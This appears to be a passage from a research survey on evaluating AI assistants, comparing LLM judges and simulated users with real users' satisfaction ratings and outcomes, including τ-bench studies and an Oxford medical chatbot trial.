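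The researchers also tried Likert scales (numbered rating scales) with four to seven points. With these, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 caught between 42.6% and 59.4% of the bad cases, compared with 55.7% to 65.1% when they answered yes or no. A scale also requires someone to decide which scores count as dissatisfied. A user who pressed "dislike" never chose a number, so the data doesn't show whether 3 out of 5 is a good score or a bad one.

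Rubrics with several dimensions did worst. Using rubrics from three earlier evaluation projects, including MT-Bench, the same three models caught only 20.0% to 42.4% of the bad cases. Such rubrics score several qualities separately and combine the scores, but a single fault can be enough to annoy a user. The most common fault in the bad cases was wordiness, at 34.3%, followed by incomplete work at 24.8%. Factual errors accounted for 11.0%. A reply that is accurate, thorough and three times too long can therefore get a high total from a rubric and a dislike from the user. (Claude Opus 4.7 assigned these reasons and people checked the resulting categories, so they are not the users' own explanations.)

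Splitting the question into parts can work if human ratings determine how to combine the answers. In *LLM-Rubric* (2025), a model that rated user satisfaction directly did worse than always guessing the average rating, which gave a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.82 points. When the model answered eight narrower questions and the method calibrated its answers to individual human judges, the error fell by about half. Halving the error leaves a quarter of the variance, so the method explained about three-quarters of the variation in the ratings. The rubrics in the UXBench comparison were not calibrated this way.

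### The Trendyol shopping assistant

UXBench has equal numbers of good and bad cases, but most users who rate an AI product are satisfied. In *Whom to Trust?*, Türkmen and Keleş (2026), who work at Trendyol, Türkiye's largest e-commerce platform, tested judges on about 150,000 interactions from the platform. When a shopper asks about a product, Trendyol's assistant writes a reply based on similar questions that sellers have already answered. Shoppers can give the reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 77.2% of the ratings were positive.

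Each judge received the question, the retrieved answers, the assistant's reply, the instructions the assistant was given and ten worked examples, then predicted whether the shopper was satisfied. The share of dissatisfied shoppers that each judge identified, shown in the table, is calculated from the published agreement and satisfaction rates.

| Judge | Predicted satisfied | Agreement with shoppers | Cohen's kappa | Dissatisfied shoppers found |
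|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.5% | 0.15 | 49% |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 72.5% | 0.23 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6% | 73.5% | 0.20 | 34% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 78.7% | 75.0% | 0.27 | 42% |
| Always "satisfied" | 100% | 77.2% | 0 | 0% |

A program that always answered "satisfied" would have agreed with shoppers 77.2% of the time, more often than any of the judges did. But all four judges have a kappa above zero, so their grades did reflect something about the shoppers' reactions. The confidence intervals suggest that Gemini and Claude graded only about 10,000 interactions each, which is still enough to rule out luck.

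### Why a matching average can mislead

OpenAI's o4-mini predicted that 76.3% of shoppers were satisfied, less than one percentage point below the true figure. This is the most encouraging result for model-based judges, but it does not by itself show that a judge could replace shoppers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Suppose that of 1,000 shoppers who leave ratings, 772 are satisfied and 228 are not. At the rates above, o4-mini would flag 237 conversations as unsatisfactory, about 95 from dissatisfied shoppers and 142 from satisfied ones. It would miss the other 133 dissatisfied shoppers. The average is close to correct because the 142 false alarms and the 133 misses nearly cancel out.

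A random sample of 237 conversations would include about 54 dissatisfied shoppers, so o4-mini does better than chance. Someone looking for dissatisfied shoppers would find them nearly twice as fast by reading the conversations it flagged. But six out of ten flagged conversations would be false alarms, and more than half of the dissatisfied shoppers would not be flagged.

The average could also stop matching if the assistant got worse. o4-mini flags about 42% of dissatisfied shoppers and 18% of satisfied ones. If those rates stayed the same while true dissatisfaction doubled from 23% to 46%, the judge's reported rate would rise from 24% to only about 29%, and a team tracking it could easily underestimate the decline.

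In some parts of the Trendyol data, the satisfaction rate o4-mini predicted does not match the actual rate. It was too lenient on questions about a seller, such as shipping or packaging, predicting that 70.4% of shoppers were satisfied when 64.9% were. When the retrieved answers had little to do with the question, it was much too harsh, predicting 46.3% when 61.1% were satisfied.

### Different complaints

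Shoppers who gave a thumbs-down could choose one of four reasons. Türkmen and Keleş compared their choices with those the judges made from the same list.

| Source | Incomplete | Misleading or incorrect | Unclear | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | 62.3% | 14.2% | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 62.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 52.9% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 52.8% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
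| Claude 4 Sonnet | 59.1% | 39.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

Most dissatisfied shoppers wanted more information, while three of the four judges mostly flagged errors. The judges hardly ever flagged a reply as unclear, although nearly one in six dissatisfied shoppers made that complaint. A team that relied on the judges' reasons would focus on accuracy and might not fix the shoppers' most common complaint.

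The rows describe different conversations, because each judge gave reasons only for the replies it had flagged. The judges, unlike the shoppers, could also compare a reply with the retrieved answers and see that the assistant had made something up. A shopper might be happy with a confident wrong answer. Türkmen and Keleş regard shoppers' ratings as unreliable in such cases. The ratings are a poor guide to accuracy, but the shopper was still satisfied at that moment, and the judge had to predict that satisfaction. A developer would want to know about both accuracy and satisfaction.

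Some of the disagreement probably comes from the prompt. It told the judges to penalise unsupported statements and to reward the reply "I am sorry, I do not know" when the retrieved answers were no help or when a shopper made a request of the seller, such as asking for an item in red. Shoppers are unlikely to rate that reply as highly. When they gave the assistant a command, 73.7% were satisfied, but Gemini and Claude both predicted about 88%. The judges were partly assessing whether the assistant had followed Trendyol's rules. A prompt that asked only how the shopper would react might bring their judgements closer to the shoppers' own, but the study did not test one.

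### Harsh judges and a favourable case

Judges can also be harsher than users. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) collected user ratings of OpenHands, an AI agent that writes and repairs software. Users could give it one to five stars after each piece of work. The 1,747 rated sessions averaged 4.07 stars. The researchers then had three models predict the ratings from the full record of each session.

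The judges' predictions had correlations of only 0.14 to 0.23 with the users' ratings. They were also too low, and OpenAI's o3 rarely gave five stars. Their mean squared errors were between 2.04 and 2.52. Always guessing the average rating would have done better, as the results of a simple statistical model in the same study show. That model had an error of 1.39 and a correlation of 0.24 with the ratings. For any prediction with error E and correlation r, the variance of the ratings can be at most

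E / (1 − r²) = 1.39 / (1 − 0.24²) ≈ 1.5

Always guessing the average gives an error equal to the variance, so it has a lower error than all three judges, much as always guessing "satisfied" does at Trendyol. Making every judge a little stricter wouldn't fix this, because the UXBench judges were too lenient and these three were too harsh.

The best result for an untrained judge comes from customer support. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) had GPT-4.1 read support conversations at a consumer-goods company and predict each customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between predictions and customer ratings was 0.65 for 385 conversations rated in the chat. It was 0.54 for 81 cases with a follow-up survey, where 94% of the predictions were within one point of the customer's rating. Hong and Potteiger work for Dimension Labs, whose platform did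 the scoring, so an independent replication would be valuable. The 0.65 correlation is still far above those for the coding agent.

On average, the predictions for the chat ratings were almost exactly right, but 83 of them were wrong by at least two points. Hong and Potteiger read all 83 conversations. The judge had scored 39 too high, often because the assistant was polite and fluent but did not finish the job. When one customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg bag, the assistant kept offering general guidance, and the customer gave a rating of 1 where the judge had predicted 4. In most of the 44 conversations that the judge scored too low, the problem was still unsolved at the end but the customer didn't blame the assistant. One person who asked for a human gave the top rating after the assistant passed the request on.

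Without these 83 conversations, the correlation rises to 0.91, but removing the worst errors will improve any predictor's score. Hong and Potteiger acknowledge that this is not validation. A developer couldn't remove the same conversations, because identifying them requires the customers' ratings.

### How far can the labels be trusted?

All these comparisons treat the user's feedback as the truth, but users rarely give any. Only about 5% of OpenHands interactions and 6% of the 8,880 support conversations received a rating. If the users who respond differ from those who don't, a judge that matches the ratings may still be wrong about how satisfied everyone else was.

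Hong and Potteiger estimated the size of this difference by running their judge on all the conversations. It predicted an average satisfaction of 3.62 for customers who gave a rating and 2.91 for those who did not. This suggests that the company's surveys make its service look better than it is. The estimate depends on the judge being accurate for customers who gave no rating, though, which nobody can check. At OpenHands, Chen and colleagues found that users who gave ratings sent more messages, but the sessions were otherwise similar. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) predicts ratings from written survey comments. About half the respondents in its sample gave 9 or 10. The paper recommends using predicted ratings alongside survey scores rather than in place of them.

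Self-selection also affects how poorly the judges appear to perform. Always answering "satisfied" is hard to beat at Trendyol because 77% of the shoppers who responded were satisfied. If half of all shoppers were dissatisfied, that answer would be right 50% of the time, and o4-mini, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, would be right about 62% of the time, even though it would be no better at recognising unhappy shoppers.

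Researchers can avoid self-selection by paying participants to rate everything. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 6,474 replies that 90 people had rated while planning trips, recipes and the like with an AI assistant. Judges given no information about the individual user produced scores that correlated with the ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21. Reusing the scores that the same person had given in similar earlier situations raised the correlation to 0.33. These judges all ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model, so a leading model might do better.

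Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, interviewed 21 researchers while they used a tool that writes literature reports tailored to their interests. The participants judged the tool's output 1,044 times and were satisfied 73% of the time. Four judges then tried to predict these reactions on a set with two liked outputs for every disliked one. The judges had the same material as the participants, along with a definition of the possible fault and six examples, but none did significantly better than always answering "liked". The test was strict because one of the two liked outputs was chosen to resemble the disliked one as closely as possible. A judge could also have some skill and still fail to beat that baseline, as at Trendyol.

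Even complete ratings are an imperfect measure of how well a system worked. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), participants received different descriptions of the AI model they were about to use, and their ratings reflected their expectations more than the model's performance. A judge that reads only the conversation can't see those expectations, so some of its apparent errors may be cases where it assessed the reply sensibly and the user was reacting to something other than the reply.

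Another problem with UXBench is that models helped to choose its bad cases. A failure that another model can recognise and rate as severe should be easier for a judge to detect than an ordinary dislike, so the benchmark may overstate how well judges do. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results allow a rough check. Its average accuracy across satisfied and dissatisfied users was 63% on UXBench and, by calculation, about 60% at Trendyol, where models did not select the cases. The tasks and prompts differ, but the similar results suggest that the selection did not make UXBench much easier.

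If that is right, newer judges might also do better at Trendyol, where the study used models from 2024 and 2025. If Claude Opus 4.7 were as accurate there as it was on UXBench, it would agree with about 83% of Trendyol's shoppers, six percentage points more than a judge that always answered "satisfied". It would still miss nearly four in ten dissatisfied shoppers, and more than a third of those it marked as dissatisfied would actually be satisfied.

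## Can a simulated user stand in for a real one?

A judge of user satisfaction needs a conversation to read, but a product that hasn't launched has no users to provide one. Many developers therefore have another AI model play the user. This simulated user gets a goal and a few personal details, chats with the system under test, and sometimes rates it afterwards.

### A customer with a hidden goal

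*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark of this kind from the company Sierra. It tests customer-service agents on 115 tasks at a fictional online shop and 50 at a fictional airline.

In one of the shop tasks, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. According to the instruction, she is also in debt, sad and very brief.

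The benchmark's program puts this instruction into the prompt of a language model, originally GPT-4, and hides it from the agent. The model writes Mei's opening message. The agent has the shop's policy and tools for reading and changing the shop's database, and at each step it either calls a tool or replies to Mei. The model playing Mei receives the agent's replies but not its tool calls. It answers each reply until it sends a stop signal to end the conversation.

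Ordinary code then grades the agent. It checks that the final database shows a return request for the water bottle, with the refund going to Mei's credit card, and no other changes. It also checks that the agent's messages include both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

This method requires an instruction that leads to only one correct outcome. If the instruction doesn't specify a payment method, for example, the simulated user may choose a different one each time, and the code will mark the agent wrong even though it did what the customer asked. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times to find such problems. They also acknowledge that an agent can pass without serving the customer properly, for example by processing the return before Mei has confirmed it.

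Simulated users make it cheap to repeat a test. If an agent succeeds in c out of n attempts at a task, the estimated chance that it would succeed in k attempts out of k is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its chance of completing a task eight times out of eight was below 25%. Eight attempts at 115 tasks take 920 conversations. At Yao and colleagues' price of $0.23 per conversation, the simulated user costs about $210 for all of them.

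Later benchmarks use the same basic design. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, in which the simulated user can also call tools, as a customer might while following a technician's advice. *T1-Bench* (2026) covers more kinds of service and also needs no people during a test.

A simulated user has to behave like a customer during the conversation, and some developers also ask it to rate the agent as a customer would. τ-bench uses the simulated user only for the conversation, because code grades the agent. A model that is good at behaving like a customer may be bad at rating like one, and vice versa, so researchers need to test the two abilities separately.

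### People and simulators on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) tested both jobs in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. "Sim2Real gap" is a robotics term for the difference between a simulation and the real world. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to take the simulated user's place in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three people attempted each task, for a total of 495 conversations.

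Each participant played the customer in the instruction and chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2. They then answered a questionnaire about whether the agent had completed the task and what the conversation had been like. The researchers also ran 31 models as simulated users on the same tasks with the same agent.

They combined the results into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, which is the average of six scores. Four of them compare behaviour:

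- communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages
- information, meaning how much detail the user gives and how early
- clarification, which covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty
- reaction to errors, which covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach

For each behaviour, the researchers compared the simulator's rate M with the rate H among people:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

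For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks", compared with 15.3% of people's messages. Equal rates would score 100, and these rates score 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48.

The fifth score measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures how closely a model's questionnaire answers match people's. The table shows five of the 31 simulators. The row for people compares the three groups of participants with one another.

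| Who played the user | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Agent success | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
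| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |

DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator, at 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people. It came close to people on information, reaction to errors and agent success, but was far from them on style and ratings. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. UserLM-8B was trained specifically to imitate users, but it also scored well below people.

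People's score of 97.4 on ratings looks too high. It means their answers differed by less than 3% of the scale on average, even though most questions had only three to five options and each person was rating a different conversation. The comparison between people may have used averages, which would hold the models to a stricter standard. But this can't explain most of the difference in the index between people and models. If people had scored 74.3 on ratings, as DeepSeek did, their index would still be about 89.

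### An easier customer

Simulated customers tend to write like AI assistants. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. When an agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, began with "Sure!", answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The simulated conversation took three turns, and the participant's took eight.

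Simulators also tend to volunteer details early. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5 mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. When one agent looked up the wrong flight booking, the human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised for not knowing the right booking number and suggested one for the agent to start with.

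*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a study at Tsinghua University, found even larger differences. It compared 1,856 simulated conversations with 2,124 in which people planned trips, meals, gifts or courses of study. The simulated users gave only positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25% for people, and promised to follow the assistant's advice in 96%, compared with 14% for people. Both groups approached the tasks in a similar order, usually asking for an overall plan first and then refining parts of it. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because people talked to a wider range of AI assistants than the simulators did.

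An agreeable customer who provides all the details is easier to help. In the Carnegie Mellon study, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It did worse with the four models trained to imitate users, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complicated instructions. In a medical trial at Oxford, chatbots also appeared more successful with simulated patients than with real participants.

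### Generous ratings

To test the second job, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 complete the questionnaire for the same conversations that people had rated. It rated what the conversations were like far more positively than people did. Its average rating for whether the agent seemed human-like was 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale, more than half the distance between the lowest and highest answers. Its average rating for whether the customer would use the agent again was 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. Its overall score for the agent was also higher than people's, by 18% of the scale, but it rated task completion slightly lower than they did.

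In the Tsinghua study, simulated users' ratings were too high and barely varied with quality, so subtracting a constant would do little to correct them. Simulated users rated the level of detail in the assistant's replies from 0 to 2 and gave the top mark in 99.7% of conversations. Outside annotators who read those conversations gave it in 88.9%, and people rating their own conversations gave it in 68.3%.

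### When the check and the customer disagree

τ-bench grades agents with code, so generous ratings don't affect the grades. But the grades had little relation to whether participants thought the agent had succeeded. Participants reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the code's check and in 67% of those that passed. They rated the other 33% of the passing conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful. By these figures, Cohen's kappa between the check and the participants would be about zero. Participants' ratings of efficiency and the other qualities were also nearly the same in both groups.

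The check can still be right when the customer disagrees. If an agent sends a refund to the wrong card, the database shows the mistake, but the customer may leave satisfied before noticing it. A customer can also truthfully report that the agent did not do what they asked when company policy required it to refuse. The questionnaire had a separate answer for refusals that the agent clearly explained, and 81% of those conversations passed the check. Some of the 33% are probably refusals of this kind.

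In other cases the check may be wrong. A participant who misreads the instruction and orders a different lamp can get what they asked for, and the agent will still fail the check. Later audits also found faulty tasks and grading rules in τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues gave people and simulators the same tasks, so these faults affect the absolute success rates more than the comparison between the two groups. The faults matter more for the 70.6% figure, because a faulty rule can fail an agent that did its job.

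The study has other limits. The participants were role-playing, with no real order to return and nothing to lose if the agent failed. They all lived in the United States and talked to the same agent. The ranking of five simulators stayed mostly the same when the researchers repeated part of the simulation with an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they did not test people with that agent.

The behaviour scores also come from simple word matching, so an angry word counts as a reaction to an error even if the agent made none. GPT-5 screened the human conversations for how well participants had played their part and answered the questionnaire. In a test on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If it tended to reject unusual but genuine behaviour, the study may understate how much people differ from simulators.

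*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that studies like this measure simulators against role-players, and uses real purchase outcomes instead. It also describes ConvApparel, a Google collection of 4,146 clothes-shopping conversations in which people talked to both good and bad recommendation systems. Google's researchers told a simulated shopper to quit if it became too annoyed, but its behaviour still differed from people's.

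### Whom does the simulator resemble?

A simulator may also be a better stand-in for some groups of people than for others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each participant attempted four of 18 shop tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent.

The researchers first ran GPT-4o as both agent and simulated user, five times per task, and chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). This made the average simulated success rate 50%. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which is fairly close to that average, but the differences at individual levels were large. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and with only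 39.0% on the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

To summarise these differences, Seshadri and colleagues calculated a calibration error:

error = Σ wᵢ × |success with peopleᵢ − success with simulatorᵢ|

Here i is the difficulty level and wᵢ is its share of the human conversations. The error for American participants was 15.1 percentage points.

Some of this error would appear even with a perfect simulator. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some tasks at the 0% level probably had true rates above 0%, and some at the 100% level probably had true rates below 100%. When the researchers told the simulated user to be less polite and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 moved to a different level, though some of these may have moved by chance.

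This problem can't explain the differences between groups, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated runs.

| Participants | Agent success | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
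| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The clearest result is that the agent served speakers of African American Vernacular English less well than the other American dialect group, and the simulator was also less accurate at predicting their results. The difference in success remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The study recruited white speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between these groups.

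The evidence about countries is weaker. Agent success did not differ by a statistically significant amount between countries. About 40 people with four tasks each provide roughly 27 conversations per difficulty level, so even a perfect simulator would show an error of nearly five percentage points by chance. The simulator fitted Indian participants six points worse than young speakers of Standard American English, which is only suggestive.

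Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to see who had caused the failure. With simulated users, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of cases and the user alone in 40.0%. With people, the agent was at fault in 24.5% and the user in 62.2%. The researchers attribute the difference to people's ambiguity, misunderstandings and partial compliance.

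An agent has to cope with all of these in real use, so a test that leaves them out is too easy. But some of the mistakes may come from the role-play. A participant working from an instruction sheet can forget that the customer wanted the refund on a gift card, and a real customer is less likely to forget what they want. Real customers might therefore be easier to serve than these participants, and the true gap between people and simulators could be smaller than it appears in either study.

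### Giving the simulator a profile

Some of these problems might arise because a short instruction gives the model little information about how a particular person writes or reacts. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detailed profile helps in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine AI assistants on either a mathematics problem or a document such as an email or a story. People chose their own problem or topic and rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

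For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a profile of the person, including what they already understood, how long their messages were and how they responded to suggestions. GPT-4o then played that person in a new conversation with the same assistant about the same task, and separately rated the assistant in that conversation. The researchers compared these ratings with the ones people had given.

| Rank correlation with people's ratings | Mathematics, no profile | Mathematics, with profile | Documents, no profile | Documents, with profile |
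|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 group averages | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistant averages | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The best-known results are for the 27 groups, each combining one assistant with one difficulty level or document type. The profiles clearly helped at the group level. Each group contains about 16 conversations, so averaging removes much of the variation between individuals. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its correlations with people's ratings were 0.83 for mathematics and 0.89 for documents. The correlations for simulated conversations with profiles came fairly close to these, at least in mathematics.

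For single conversations, the correlations were low with or without a profile. Individual ratings are hard to predict because people often disagree about the same assistant. Among pairs of people who worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, 56% gave ratings that differed by more than one point.

The last row shows how well the simulator ranked the assistants. It did very well in mathematics, even without a profile. It did poorly with documents, but there the assistants were hard to separate because people's average ratings for seven of the nine were between 8.45 and 8.82. In a later test of 18 assistants, including GPT-5, the simulated ratings for documents were between 8.82 and 9.10 for 17 of them. This method can identify a bad system more easily than it can choose among good ones, as Han's team also found with judges of interview interpretations.

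The test may also have favored the profiles, because GPT-4o drew each one from the same conversation whose rating the profile would later help to predict. The full profile included how the person expressed emotions such as frustration, which could reveal something about how well the conversation had gone. A developer testing an unreleased product would have to use profiles from other conversations, and those might work less well.

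A general instruction to act more like a person can't replace a profile. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, about twice the human rate, and it expressed less emotion. Its User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

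Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated user a typical name and a home city from one of the three countries outside the United States. The calibration error fell by 7.9 percentage points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. A developer who added such details without comparing the simulator with real people wouldn't know whether the details had improved it.

Researchers are now training models to write the profiles. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 mini to judge how closely a simulated user's behaviour matches the original person's. When the judge's scores for two simulations differed by one point, its preference matched the human label in 33 of 41 cases (80.5%). When they differed by three points or more, the match rate was 97.4%. But Dou and colleagues found that the simulators with the most realistic messages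 did not always produce the ratings that best matched people's.

### What simulators are good for

Simulated users are attractive mainly because they are cheaper than real ones. In SimulatorArena, a conversation with a profile-based simulator cost about $0.10, compared with $5.33 to $6.50 for one with a person. A developer can run thousands of simulated conversations after every change to an agent, which is impractical with people. These runs can show whether the agent has become less consistent, calls the wrong tool or forgets the second half of a request. The agent is also at fault for a larger share of failures in simulations than in conversations with people, so reviewing failed simulations is a fairly efficient way to find its mistakes.

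A developer comparing versions of an agent needs to keep the simulated user the same. Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, and GPT-4o's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two published scores can therefore differ by about nine percentage points even if the agents are equally good. Running the test with several simulators shows whether a ranking depends on one of them, but the simulators may all be similarly polite and patient.

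A simulated success rate is a poor estimate of how often an agent will succeed with customers. Simulated users are usually easier to serve, but the rate still isn't a safe upper limit, because people sometimes succeeded on tasks where every simulated run had failed. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to see whether the agents rank in the same order.

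## Do good automated scores predict results when people use the system?

Simulated users are one way to predict how well a system will work with people. Developers also use a simpler method. They test the system by itself on exam questions or programming tasks and assume that a higher score means it will be more useful. To check that assumption, researchers have to measure what people achieve with the system, such as a correct decision, a software repair that a project accepts, or a patient's recovery.

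### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oxford asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they had a medical problem at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a severe headache during an evening at the cinema. Each scenario also described the person's daily life and medical history, including irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

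Participants chose which healthcare service they needed from five options, ranging from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The correct choice was the one the three doctors had agreed on. Participants were also asked to name all the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Four other doctors had listed plausible conditions for each scenario, and a response counted as correct if it included at least one condition from their combined list, even if it also included wrong ones.

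The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most turned to a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios and both questions directly to the three models.

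| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

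The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which works out at a little under half of cases. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of service. Participants chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

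In a summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement than with a chatbot. The results support this for naming conditions, but the chatbots made no measurable difference to people's choice of service, which determines the care a patient gets.

Participants who had used GPT-4o were nonetheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend AI chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes. A developer relying on that survey question would have concluded that GPT-4o helped.

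### Where the information was lost

In the first three rows of the table, models given the whole scenario named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but one came up in only about 69% of their conversations with people. After those conversations, participants named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, so the larger drop came between the conversation and the participant's answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out what had gone wrong. In 16, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. In another published example, a participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

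Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice substantially. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, caused in this scenario by bleeding on the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A sudden onset is an important warning sign, so the model had some reason to treat the two messages differently, although Bean and colleagues describe this as inconsistency. Its more serious mistake was failing to ask the second person how the headache had started, as a doctor would have done.

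The models made other mistakes that had little to do with missing information. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the scenario. Another gave a user in the UK part of an American phone number and then recommended calling Australia's emergency line.

Even when the conversation contained a correct suggestion, participants had trouble recognising it. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Because wrong guesses carried no penalty, a participant who listed every condition in the conversation would have been correct about 69% of the time, although a long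 list would be of limited help to a real patient.

The same scoring rule makes the drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% harder to interpret. A longer list is more likely to contain a correct condition, and a model answering alone may well list more conditions than a participant would type, which could explain some of the drop. The comparison with the control group is fairer because people in both groups answered the same question.

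### Two predictions that failed

A developer would not normally run a trial with 1,298 people before releasing a chatbot, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests could have predicted the trial's results.

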